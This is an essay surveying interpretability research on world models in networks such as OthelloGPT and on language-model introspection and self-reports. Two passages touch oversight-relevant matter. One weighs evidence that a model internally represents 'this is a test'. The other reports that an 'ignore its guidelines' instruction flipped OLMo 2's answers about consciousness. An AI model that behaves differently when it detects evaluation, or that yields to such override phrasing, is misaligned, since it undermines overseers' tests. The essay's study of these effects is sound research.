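OthelloGPT appears to rely partly on local rules. Beckmann and Queloz describe 2024 work by Lin and colleagues, who found a rule that updates certain squares only when a player has just moved to A4 and particular neighbouring squares are occupied. Other parts of the network detect patterns that make one specific move legal. "Clock neurons" track how far the game has gone and favour moves that tend to be legal at that stage, such as those at the edge. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* describes a more regular family of rules, each covering one direction and a certain number of discs to flip.

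Nanda and colleagues found another kind of shortcut. If the network always computed the board before the legal moves, the correct board should appear at an earlier layer than the correct moves. From about the middle of the game, the moves sometimes appeared first, and this became more common towards the end. By then, few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so a simpler calculation may be enough. But editing the network's internal board still changed the moves it predicted in these late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the network was also using its board.

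These findings count against the idea that Othello-GPT learned the rules of Othello as a person would state them, because a rule about A4 doesn't help with the same pattern elsewhere on the board. Othello-GPT may still represent the board, since many local rules can together produce an accurate representation that the network uses. Knowing how the network computes the board is more useful for predicting when it will fail than knowing whether it represents the board at all.

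### Why legal moves are weak evidence

A network can make legal moves almost every time without representing the state of the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a version of Connect 4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. A move is illegal only if its column is full. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

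They propose two stricter tests for domains with a fixed set of states and fixed rules for moving between them:

- **Compression:** if two different histories lead to the same state, the network should allow the same continuations after both.
- **Distinction:** if two histories lead to different states, the network should allow the continuations that are legal after only one of them in that case and not in the other.

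The random player passes the first test but fails the second completely. Both tests use sequences of moves, because two states may differ only in what is legal many moves later.

### Taxi routes on an impossible map

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to networks trained to give directions in Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated routes on a map with 4,580 intersections. Each training example listed the start, the destination and a series of compass directions. One network learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after street lengths had been varied at random to mimic traffic, and a third from random walks. The networks used the design of GPT-2, an early language model, and had between 89 million and 1.5 billion parameters.

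Stricter tests cast doubt on whether the three networks had learned the city, even though between 96% and 99% of their routes between new pairs of points were valid. The first network also found the shortest route 97% of the time.

| | Shortest routes | Shortest routes, varied lengths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
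| Compression score (maximum 1) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction score (recall, maximum 1) | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, 1% of turns changed | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% of turns changed | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 75% of turns changed | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The last three rows cover detours, in which the researchers replaced some of the network's turns with other legal ones, always leaving a valid way to the destination. The first network's training routes averaged about 41 tokens, so changing 1% of turns would put at least one detour in roughly a third of routes that long. The share of valid routes fell by nearly a third, which suggests that one unexpected turn was usually enough to make a route invalid.

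The researchers also drew the map implied by 6,400 routes from the network trained on random walks. Their method added a false street only when a route could not otherwise fit. The map still contained streets running in impossible directions and many that would have to pass over others. As a control, they inserted random errors into correct routes at the network's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone did not explain the flaws in the network's map.

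One objection is that a network trained on shortest routes should learn to avoid legal but pointless turns. The tests count a turn as allowed only if the network gives it a probability above 1%, so this would lower the distinction score. The objection applies less to the compression score, because the best route onward from an intersection doesn't depend on how the taxi got there.

The third network produced the impossible map and failed the compression test half the time, but it coped very well with detours, so an incoherent world model doesn't always make a system fragile. Training data seems to matter a great deal. The second network was just as large as the third but did no better than the first. The third probably did better because it learned from random walks, which include places and turns that efficient routes never do.

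The pattern was the same in Othello. The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games did well on both tests and played almost perfectly after detours. A version trained on expert games did badly on both tests and failed after a single detour. So the test that revealed the taxi networks' flaws supports the claim that the Othello-GPT trained on random games tracks the board.

Vafa and colleagues also tested eight general language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. "Ann is in seat 1 and Bob is in seat 2" and "Cat is in seat 3 and Ann is in seat 1" describe the same seating, so a model should accept the same further statements after either. GPT-4 solved every puzzle with a complete set of clues but scored only 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction. These models are several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to how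 current models would do.

### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance from the Sun, and the same law applied to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

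Researchers trained a transformer on simulated solar systems, and it predicted orbits well even in systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to predict the force on a planet. A network that had organised its knowledge around Newton's law should have needed few examples to predict the rest correctly. But the transformer predicted forces poorly, and when the researchers searched for a formula that fitted its predictions, they got nonsensical laws that changed with the part of the data they used.

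The experiment is one case of a general method, the inductive bias probe. Researchers give a trained network many small new tasks whose answers depend only on the state of the world, and look at how it generalises. If the answers are yes or no and m(x) is the network's answer for input x, they measure two probabilities across the tasks:

P( m(x) = m(x′) | x and x′ lead to the same state )

P( m(x) ≠ m(x′) | x and x′ lead to different states )

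The first should be close to 1, and the second should be high. A network that gave the same answer to everything would score 1 on the first and 0 on the second.

On Othello, networks tended to treat two boards alike if both had the same legal next moves, even when the discs were different. This can be reconciled with the successful edits to Othello-GPT's board. A network may use the whole board to choose a move but build on its list of legal moves when it learns something new, because that list is closer to its output.

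#### The effect of the network's design

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure on orbits to how the network received its data. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token, so two neighbouring positions were as unrelated at the start of training as two random words. Liu and colleagues examined the released network and found that it had learned only a rough map of space, in which a circular orbit looked like a blurred cloud. The network therefore couldn't measure the distance to the Sun accurately enough to work out a force that depends on it.

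They gave a new network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. But this let small errors build up as the network predicted one position from another, so they added noise to the training data to make the network more robust. It then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had.

To get from Kepler to Newton, they limited how much of the past the network could see. If r(t) is the planet's position relative to the Sun and Δt is a short interval, Newton's law gives approximately

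r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM r(t) Δt² / |r(t)|³

where G is the gravitational constant and M is the Sun's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the Sun. A network that sees a long stretch of the orbit can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. One that sees only the last few positions has too little of the curve to fit, so it needs something like the last term. With a short context, the network's internal representations did correspond to Newtonian forces.

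This shows that transformers can learn such laws, but it is weaker evidence that they normally do. The researchers already knew which law they wanted and which restriction would favour it. A language model has to learn about everything from one kind of input, and nobody limits how far back it can look to suit a particular law. The Keplerian network also shows that there are more than two possibilities. Its ellipses are coherent and accurate, not a collection of unrelated tricks, but they don't explain why planets move as they do.

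### Correct definitions and wrong uses

Language models can also be inconsistent about concepts they appear to know. In 2025, Marina Mancoridis and colleagues coined the term "Potemkin understanding" for cases where a model defines a concept correctly and then misapplies it. In their best-known example, GPT-4o explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB poem, filled a gap in such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues found similar failures in other models of the time on concepts from literature, game theory and psychology.

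They argue that a teacher can test a student's understanding of a concept with a few well-chosen questions because people misunderstand it in a limited number of ways, which those questions can rule out. If a model can misunderstand the concept in ways that no person would, the same correct answers are much weaker evidence that it understands the concept.

The rhyming example may partly reflect a separate weakness, since rhyme depends on sound and the model works with written tokens. People also state rules correctly and then break them. The model's recognition of its own mistake is stronger evidence, because it suggests that the processes that produced and evaluated the word used different information. As with the seating puzzles, these models' failure rates may not apply to current models.

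### Several mechanisms at once

Beckmann and Queloz argue that such inconsistencies arise because a language model has several ways of doing most tasks. Training puts little limit on how many mechanisms it develops, so good and bad ones run in parallel and their effects add up. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path estimates that the answer is about 92, while others determine that it ends in 95 and that its last digit is 5, and only 95 fits all of these results.

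A model can also have a good mechanism that worse ones override. Researchers have found a circuit in language models that processes the logical form of an argument. However, the models are less likely to accept "All apples are vegetations. All vegetations are institutions. Some apples are institutions" than a valid argument with sensible premises, because other mechanisms that respond to whether the content is plausible override the circuit.

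This is why both sides can cite the same network. Supporters of world models point to Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board and the edits to it that change the model's moves, while their opponents point to the rule about A4, the clock neurons and the shortcut near the end of the game. All of these are real parts of the network, but listing them can't show which side is right about its behaviour as a whole.

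The important question is how much each mechanism contributes. Beckmann and Queloz describe a method that estimates this by separating weights that matter for many different inputs from weights that matter for only a few. When researchers removed the second kind, a language model became much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but its logical reasoning largely survived. At least in that model, memorised material and general methods were partly separate.

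Beckmann and Queloz conclude that models can have real forms of understanding but don't deserve the trust we give to a person who understands. People use shortcuts too, but they can notice when a shortcut conflicts with a principle and follow the principle instead. A model's good results don't show which mechanisms produced them, so they are a weaker reason than a person's to expect good results on an unusual case.

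### Using a map and making one

Even a perfect world model supports only some claims about what a system can do. In *Map Users and Mapmakers*, Wu (2026) imagines two systems with the same accurate map of six locations and search procedure. Each can tell which locations connect and find the shortest route between any two, including routes it hasn't been asked about before. Both then receive reports on a different set of connections among six locations, covering all 15 possible pairs. Only one system builds a new map from the reports, while the other keeps its old one.

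Before the reports arrived, the two systems gave identical answers to every possible question about the original map, so no such question, however difficult, could have shown that only one of them could make a map. Wu therefore pairs each kind of evidence with the claim it supports and with a further claim that needs separate evidence.

| What researchers have shown | What this supports | What needs more evidence | Example |
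|---|---|---|---|
| The system tracks something across different presentations, and this affects its output | It recognises that thing | It can learn to recognise new things | Golden Gate Bridge feature |
| It uses a rule or structure correctly through a known mechanism | It can handle untested cases in the same domain | It can discover such a rule or structure | Othello-GPT's board |
| It repeatedly learns from full descriptions | It can learn from descriptions | It can learn from examples | A new game whose rules are in the prompt |
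| It repeatedly learns from sufficient examples | It can learn from examples | It can choose what to investigate | Puzzles in the ARC series |
| It keeps and reuses what it has learned | It remembers under those conditions | It remembers for longer or elsewhere | Notes that survive from one session to the next |

In 2023, the computer scientist Andrew Ng cited Othello-GPT as support for the view that language models build world models and, in a qualified sense, understand the world. Wu accepts this if it means that the network represents the board and uses that representation to predict moves. Othello-GPT doesn't show that the finished network could learn another game from examples, because the structure of the board was discovered by the training process, which is separate from the network it produced.

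The argument also works in the models' favour. If researchers know that a system has an accurate map and a correct search procedure, they can prove that it will find routes they have never tested.

Wu shows only that the second ability doesn't follow from the first, not that real models lack it. Puzzles in the ARC series test the second ability directly, because the solver must find a rule from a few examples. Wu notes that successful systems have often combined a model with a program that searches through possible rules and checks them, so their success can't be attributed to the model alone. This concern applies less to GPT-6 Astra, which solved many ARC-AGI-2 puzzles without any written reasoning.

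### Whether understanding needs a world model

Some critics think a world model isn't enough for understanding. Wu reports that Gupta and Pruthi argued in 2025 that a system may represent every state of a domain and every change between them without capturing the insights that explain them. In Othello, for example, a corner disc can never be flipped, because there is no square beyond it where an opponent could play to trap it. This follows from the rules, and a network that tracks the board will never flip a corner disc. But it may have no internal state that represents the general fact, which a good player uses to plan.

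A supporter could reply that this requires only a richer world model. That seems right for corner discs, since researchers could look for a representation of "safe from capture" and test whether it affects a network's choice of move.

It is also doubtful that a world model is necessary. Many people find their way around a city by landmarks and familiar routes but, if asked to draw a map, would join streets that could not meet. We would still say they know their way around, though perhaps not that they understand the layout. On an ability-based account, the test is how well they cope when a road is closed. The taxi network trained on random walks coped well with closed roads, despite its impossible map.

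### Experiments that could favour one side

Researchers could test the two views by describing a building's rooms and doors to a language model in two different orders, asking for routes each time, and then saying that one door is locked. A model that uses a single coherent map of the building should give the same answers after both descriptions and find a way around the locked door. A model that relies on a collection of shortcuts would be more likely to change its answers with the order of the description and to fail when the door is locked.

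Correct answers alone would be weak evidence, so the researchers would also look for the internal state that represents whether a certain door is open. If the model has a coherent world model, changing that state should alter every route that needs the door and no others. It should also change the answers to other kinds of questions, such as which rooms smoke could reach. If the edit changed only the kind of answer the researchers had used to find the state, that would be evidence of shortcuts.

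Finally, they could remove the model's representation of the plan and count how many answers it still got right. If it still got nearly all of them right, the model would represent the plan but hardly use it to answer. Most likely, the model relies on the plan for some answers but not others, and how much it does so could differ between a simple building and a complicated one, just as Othello-GPT relied on different mechanisms at different stages of a game.

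## How much interpretability evidence weighs against philosophical arguments

If the experiment with the building shows that a language model relies on one coherent plan of the rooms, that would settle some arguments about machine understanding and have no effect on others. Chen and colleagues imagine four scientists who disagree about whether an AI system understands anxiety. Dr M has found internal states that correspond to the main features of anxiety, Dr A has excellent test scores, Dr E has studied the system's history, and Dr P has an account of what the system does or doesn't experience. All four could accept each other's data and still disagree, because each has a different view of what understanding is.

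### What a finding can do to a claim

Evidence from inside a model can refute a claim about what it computes. One common claim is that language models learn only word statistics, meaning which words tend to appear near which others. When researchers changed Othello-GPT's internal record of one disc to describe a board that no legal game can reach, it chose moves that were legal on that board. A network that had learned only such statistics should not have done this, so the claim is false of Othello-GPT. This one exception also refutes the general claim that training on sequences can only produce word statistics, but it doesn't show how often larger models go beyond them.

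Other claims depend on a definition, and a finding can settle them only for people who accept that definition. If understanding a subject means applying one general principle to many cases, then the network that adds by rotation understands addition modulo 113, because researchers found the principle inside the network and showed that the network relies on it. Someone who thinks understanding also requires being recognised as a member of a community whose members give each other reasons could accept these findings and still deny that the network understands anything.

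If conscious experience is something beyond what a system computes, interpretability findings are not evidence for or against the claim that understanding requires it. On that view, a system with experience and one without could have the same activations. The findings also don't weaken Searle's argument, because he already grants that the computer could be running any program a researcher might find in it.

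The claim about word statistics counts against understanding only if it rules out some internal structure, and in that case experiments can test it. A sceptic may reply that the claim still holds for Othello-GPT, which learned its board from statistical patterns in lists of moves. In that sense the claim would be true of anything a network could learn from text, so it gives no reason to doubt that a model understands.

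A philosophical claim can be true, and worth taking seriously, even if interpretability evidence can't affect it. The evidence does bear on some theories of consciousness, such as higher-order theories, which require a system to represent its own representations, and global workspace theory. An experiment can show whether a model meets such a theory's condition, but not whether the theory is right. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* limits its conclusions to functional theories like these and calls its results irrelevant to theories that tie consciousness to a biological substrate.

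### Weighing a decoded "this is a test"

Most findings only raise or lower confidence in a claim. The likelihood ratio measures by how much:

likelihood ratio = P(finding | claim true) / P(finding | claim false)

odds after the finding = odds before × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 means that the finding is irrelevant.

Suppose an NLA describes an activation with the words "this is a test". The model may believe it is being tested, or it may only represent the topic of testing, as it would while reading a novel about a school exam. The verbaliser may also have generated the words without any basis in the activation. The numbers in this table are invented.

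| Explanation | Confidence before | Chance of the words if true | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model believes it is being tested | 30% | 60% | 57% |
| The model only represents the topic | 30% | 40% | 38% |
| The verbaliser made the words up | 40% | 4% | 5% |

Confidence in the belief explanation almost doubles. The chance of seeing these words is 60% under that explanation and averages about 19% under the other two, weighted by confidence in each, so the likelihood ratio is 0.60/0.19, or about 3.1. But confidence that the model only represents the topic also rises, because the finding mainly counts against the idea that the verbaliser invented the words. The likelihood ratio between the belief and topic explanations is only 1.5.

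Finding the same words at ten neighbouring tokens would favour belief over topic only slightly more than finding them at one, because a topic that stays active for ten tokens would also produce all ten descriptions. The ratio would reach 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, only if the descriptions were independent.

An intervention can provide stronger evidence. Suppose that steering the model from "test" to "homework" has a 70% chance of changing its answer about who will read its work if it has the belief, and a 10% chance if it doesn't. A change would raise confidence in the belief from 57% to 90%, and no change would lower it to 31%, roughly where it began.

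Philosophical arguments change the starting confidence in this calculation. Someone nearly convinced that language models can't have beliefs might start at 1%. With the same chances, the description would bring them to 3% and a successful intervention to 18%. Someone who thinks such beliefs are impossible by definition starts at zero and stays there.

### Checking a claim in five steps

The calculation is useful only if the claim is precise. Chen and colleagues offer a guide to making claims precise, and their own claim about Othello-GPT is a good test of it. They write that probes show Othello-GPT recovered the game's rules and states, and they treat this as evidence that it understands the world of Othello in the model-based sense.

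1. **Specify the system.** The evidence concerns one trained network, the version that learned from random games. The version trained on expert games did badly on stricter tests, and neither result is about language models in general.
2. **Specify what it is supposed to understand.** "The world of Othello" could mean the positions of the discs, the rules or good strategy. Random games contain no strategy to learn, so that can be left out.
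3. **Choose a notion of understanding.** Here it is model-based, with no requirement about history or experience.
4. **Compare the evidence with the claim.** Chen and colleagues themselves call correlational evidence about internal representations indirect at best. The experiments that edited the board are stronger evidence than the probes, and they support the claim about positions. The evidence about rules is weaker, because the network seems to rely partly on local rules that apply only to particular squares.
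5. **State the conclusion.** The network trained on random games has a model-based understanding of which player holds each square, and uses it to choose moves. Whether it understands the rules is still open.

If understanding is an ability, the edited board would be only indirect evidence of it, and the network's success after detours would matter more. Chen and colleagues think the choice between accounts of understanding can reasonably depend on what the system is for. Performance may be all that matters in a tool, but people may also want a therapist to have the right history or experience.

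### Asking the model

Asking a model about its internal state is quicker than decoding it, but the model's answer may be based on something other than that state. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes an earlier experiment on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. After writing a "crazy" sentence, a model generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting was. A different model that read the same text could infer the temperature just as well, so the report was not evidence that the first model had special access to its own setting.

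In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first released in October 2025), Lindsey planted a state in a model so that the right answer would be known. For example, Lindsey derived a direction for bread from the model's activation on the request "Tell me about bread". Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it and asked whether it detected one, while adding the bread direction to its activations. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before naming it and then named the right concept.

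It matters that the model reports noticing something before it names the word, because an injection also makes the model more likely to say that word. If researchers push a model towards "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may write "I am thinking about" and then produce the most likely next word. Saying "yes, I notice something" first takes an extra step. Lindsey treats this as evidence that the model represents its own state, but acknowledges that the evidence is indirect.

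At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials, and it reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. The injections didn't make it say yes to unrelated questions. In one failed trial, with "ocean" injected, it denied detecting anything and added that the ocean was calm. When the prompt asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept.

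#### Noticing without knowing what

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen3 235B reported an injection in 54% of its coherent answers but named the right concept in only 14%. For Llama 3.1 405B, the figures were 32% and 13%. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time.

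They conclude that the models can detect that something happened without identifying what. When they stopped the injection before Qwen began its answer, Qwen still reported an injection almost as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less often if the injection had been in later layers. Correct names also came later in the answer than wrong ones. The models may therefore produce the right word mainly because the continuing injection makes that word more likely.

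Even a model's reports of noticing an injection need careful controls. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. At one of the better settings, it claimed in 29% of its answers to feel as though it had hands. But Lederman and Mahowald found some layers where Qwen reported its own injections clearly more often than it made any of these false claims.

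*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model could notice an injection without identifying it. In Gemma 3 27B, different injected concepts activated different features, but they all suppressed the same "gate" features, which normally make the model answer no. Naming the concept relied on largely separate mechanisms in later layers. The base model reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In another model, whose training stages are public, the ability to tell whether there was an injection appeared only after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

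Training can also hide the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusals, Gemma's detection rate rose from 11% to 64%, and its rate of false reports rose from zero to 7%. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that open models' output probabilities reflected injections that their written answers denied. The probabilities carried up to 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about which of nine concepts had been injected. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection would make its own concept more probable even if the model recognised nothing.

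#### What noticing amounts to

The models may only be detecting that something is odd. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) notes that they can't reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a change to their input text. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) argues that detecting an anomaly can still be the first stage of introspection, if the model then processes the information and controls how that information appears in its answer.

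*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) raises a related doubt about another test, in which a model sees texts labelled according to its own activations and predicts the labels of new texts. When Singh and colleagues assigned the labels at random, so they no longer matched the texts' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always guessing the most common label. The model may have succeeded earlier by reading the texts rather than by detecting its own activations.

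A model's silence isn't good evidence either. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), an injected pain state changed a model's behaviour and could be decoded where the model formed its answer. The model could learn to name the state without error, but without that training it reported the state no more often than in matched controls, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

### When a report counts as evidence

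People's reports about themselves are unreliable in some of the same ways. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the processes behind their judgements, and explain those judgements using general beliefs about how such decisions work. Šekrst and Geld also describe the choice-blindness experiments that Petter Johansson and colleagues published in 2005. Participants chose which of two faces they found more attractive, and the researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking for reasons. Many participants didn't notice the swap and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

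Introspection can still be informative despite these results. A later choice-blindness study used brain signals and found that people's reports drew on both real internal evidence and misleading feedback. The feedback had more influence when the internal evidence was weak. Other researchers distinguish reporting what one attended to from explaining why one acted. Someone who says they compared two prices is more likely to be right than someone who says the price determined their choice.

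One of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness. Lindsey put the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's answer, where it made no sense, and the model called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected "bread" into the activations before that word, the model accepted it as intended. This suggests that the model used its earlier activations, not just the text, to judge whether the word was intended. It also shows that a false internal record can produce a sincere-sounding false report.

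Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, published in September, proposes three conditions that a model's report must meet to count as evidence about its internal state:

- Its content stays the same when someone rewords the question, even if the new wording assumes the opposite answer.
- "I" refers to the model under all these wordings.
- Either no stage of training on selected texts made that form of words the model's default, or the report demonstrably depends on an internal state that researchers identified independently of such reports. In the second case, changing the state while keeping the prompt fixed must change the report.

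All current assistants have been trained on selected texts, so for the kinds of report which that training installed, only the second option in the last condition is available. Šekrst asked OLMo 2, a small open model with about a billion parameters, whether it was conscious, and 23 of its 25 answers were no. When Šekrst told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, 19 of 25 were yes. The phrase "as an AI language model" appeared about 0.28 times per billion tokens in a close substitute for the model's first-phase training text, and about 2,660 times per billion in the example conversations used later. Šekrst concludes that such a model's denials of consciousness are no better evidence than its affirmations.

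Human reports meet the condition of independence because the faculty behind them depends on internal states in ways that researchers can measure separately. For example, reports of a stimulus change with its strength, and after certain kinds of brain damage they differ from what a person can detect. Lindsey's results also meet the condition, but only in a narrow domain. Researchers derived the bread direction from a request to talk about bread rather than from reports about injected thoughts. Given the later work, a model's report that it notices something deserves more trust than its report that the thought is about bread.

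Independence is less clear in other cases, such as the swaps of concepts in the J-space that Šekrst accepts as an example, because the Jacobian lens finds directions by their tendency to make a model say particular words. The directions that the workspace team built without the lens meet the condition better.

### "Thoughts", "beliefs" and experience

Words for mental states can make a finding sound as if it had already passed such tests. Šekrst and Geld report that, soon after Anthropic's announcement used the word "thoughts", news outlets described NLAs as revealing what models actually think. If a thought is just an internal state that carries information and affects a model's behaviour, some activations are thoughts. But many readers will also take the word to imply that someone is having the thought, which none of the experiments tested.

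It helps to replace the mental word with the measurement. "The model believed that even numbers earned a reward" becomes "the description mentioned a reward, and a direction built from changing that word to 'penalty' made odd answers more common". The second sentence is clumsy but doesn't imply that the state plays the other roles of a belief. But "belief" would be a useful summary if a state were accurate and coherent across many subjects and guided the model's choices, because it would let people predict behaviour nobody had tested.

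Gurnee and colleagues distinguish access consciousness from phenomenal consciousness, which is subjective experience, and study only access. Information is access-conscious if a system can use it in reasoning and in controlling speech and action. Gurnee and colleagues compare some of their results to blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual system can guess where an object is while reporting that they see nothing. In a language model, the length of a line can similarly affect where the model puts the next line break without entering the J-space.

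They are less restrained elsewhere, describing words such as "panic" in the readings as emotional reactions. They also found that when they removed the J-space, the model's descriptions of its own stream of consciousness lost their experiential character. That shows where those descriptions come from, but it is weak evidence about whether the model has experiences. The J-space contains directions that make the model more likely to say words such as "feeling", so removing them should make its reports less experiential whether or not it feels anything.

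### Who should set the standard

Šekrst argues that philosophers should say what an interpretability result would have to show before anyone treats it as evidence about a mind. Experiments can't supply that standard, because people need it to decide what the results mean. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example of a useful philosophical distinction. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the network's internal steps. Suppose a network multiplies 25 by 12 by calculating 100 × 3. An explanation that uses 25 × 10 + 25 × 2 also gives 300 but describes a different process, and a researcher who checked only the answers would not find the mistake.

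Philosophical standards can rest on doubtful assumptions too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi assume that a network contains one ideal explanation that others should match, but in the experiments on XOR, many explanations fitted the same small network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) acknowledges that philosophy does not have ready-made answers to all of the field's problems and asks for collaboration.

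Experiments can also show that a concept combines things that can occur separately. People rarely have conscious access without a sense of self, but Gurnee and colleagues found a workspace in a base model that didn't consistently take any one character's point of view. Their results also challenge theories that require recurrent loops. If a stack of layers can serve the same function, defenders of those theories must explain why the loops themselves matter. Šekrst's findings, too, could not have come from argument alone. OLMo was predicted to pick up its denials from web text about chatbots, but they came from a much smaller set of selected conversations. The hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak affected the model's self-descriptions more than any rewording of the question.

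Researchers risk adjusting a concept until their system satisfies it. If introspection meant only responding to an injected direction, the gate features in Gemma would be enough to establish it, but we would learn little about self-knowledge from finding them. A revised concept is more convincing if it also fits people. People sometimes know they have forgotten something before they can say what it is, so it is reasonable to count noticing something without being able to name it as a limited form of introspection. Researchers can guard against convenient definitions by setting their standard before an experiment and applying any revised concept only to later experiments.
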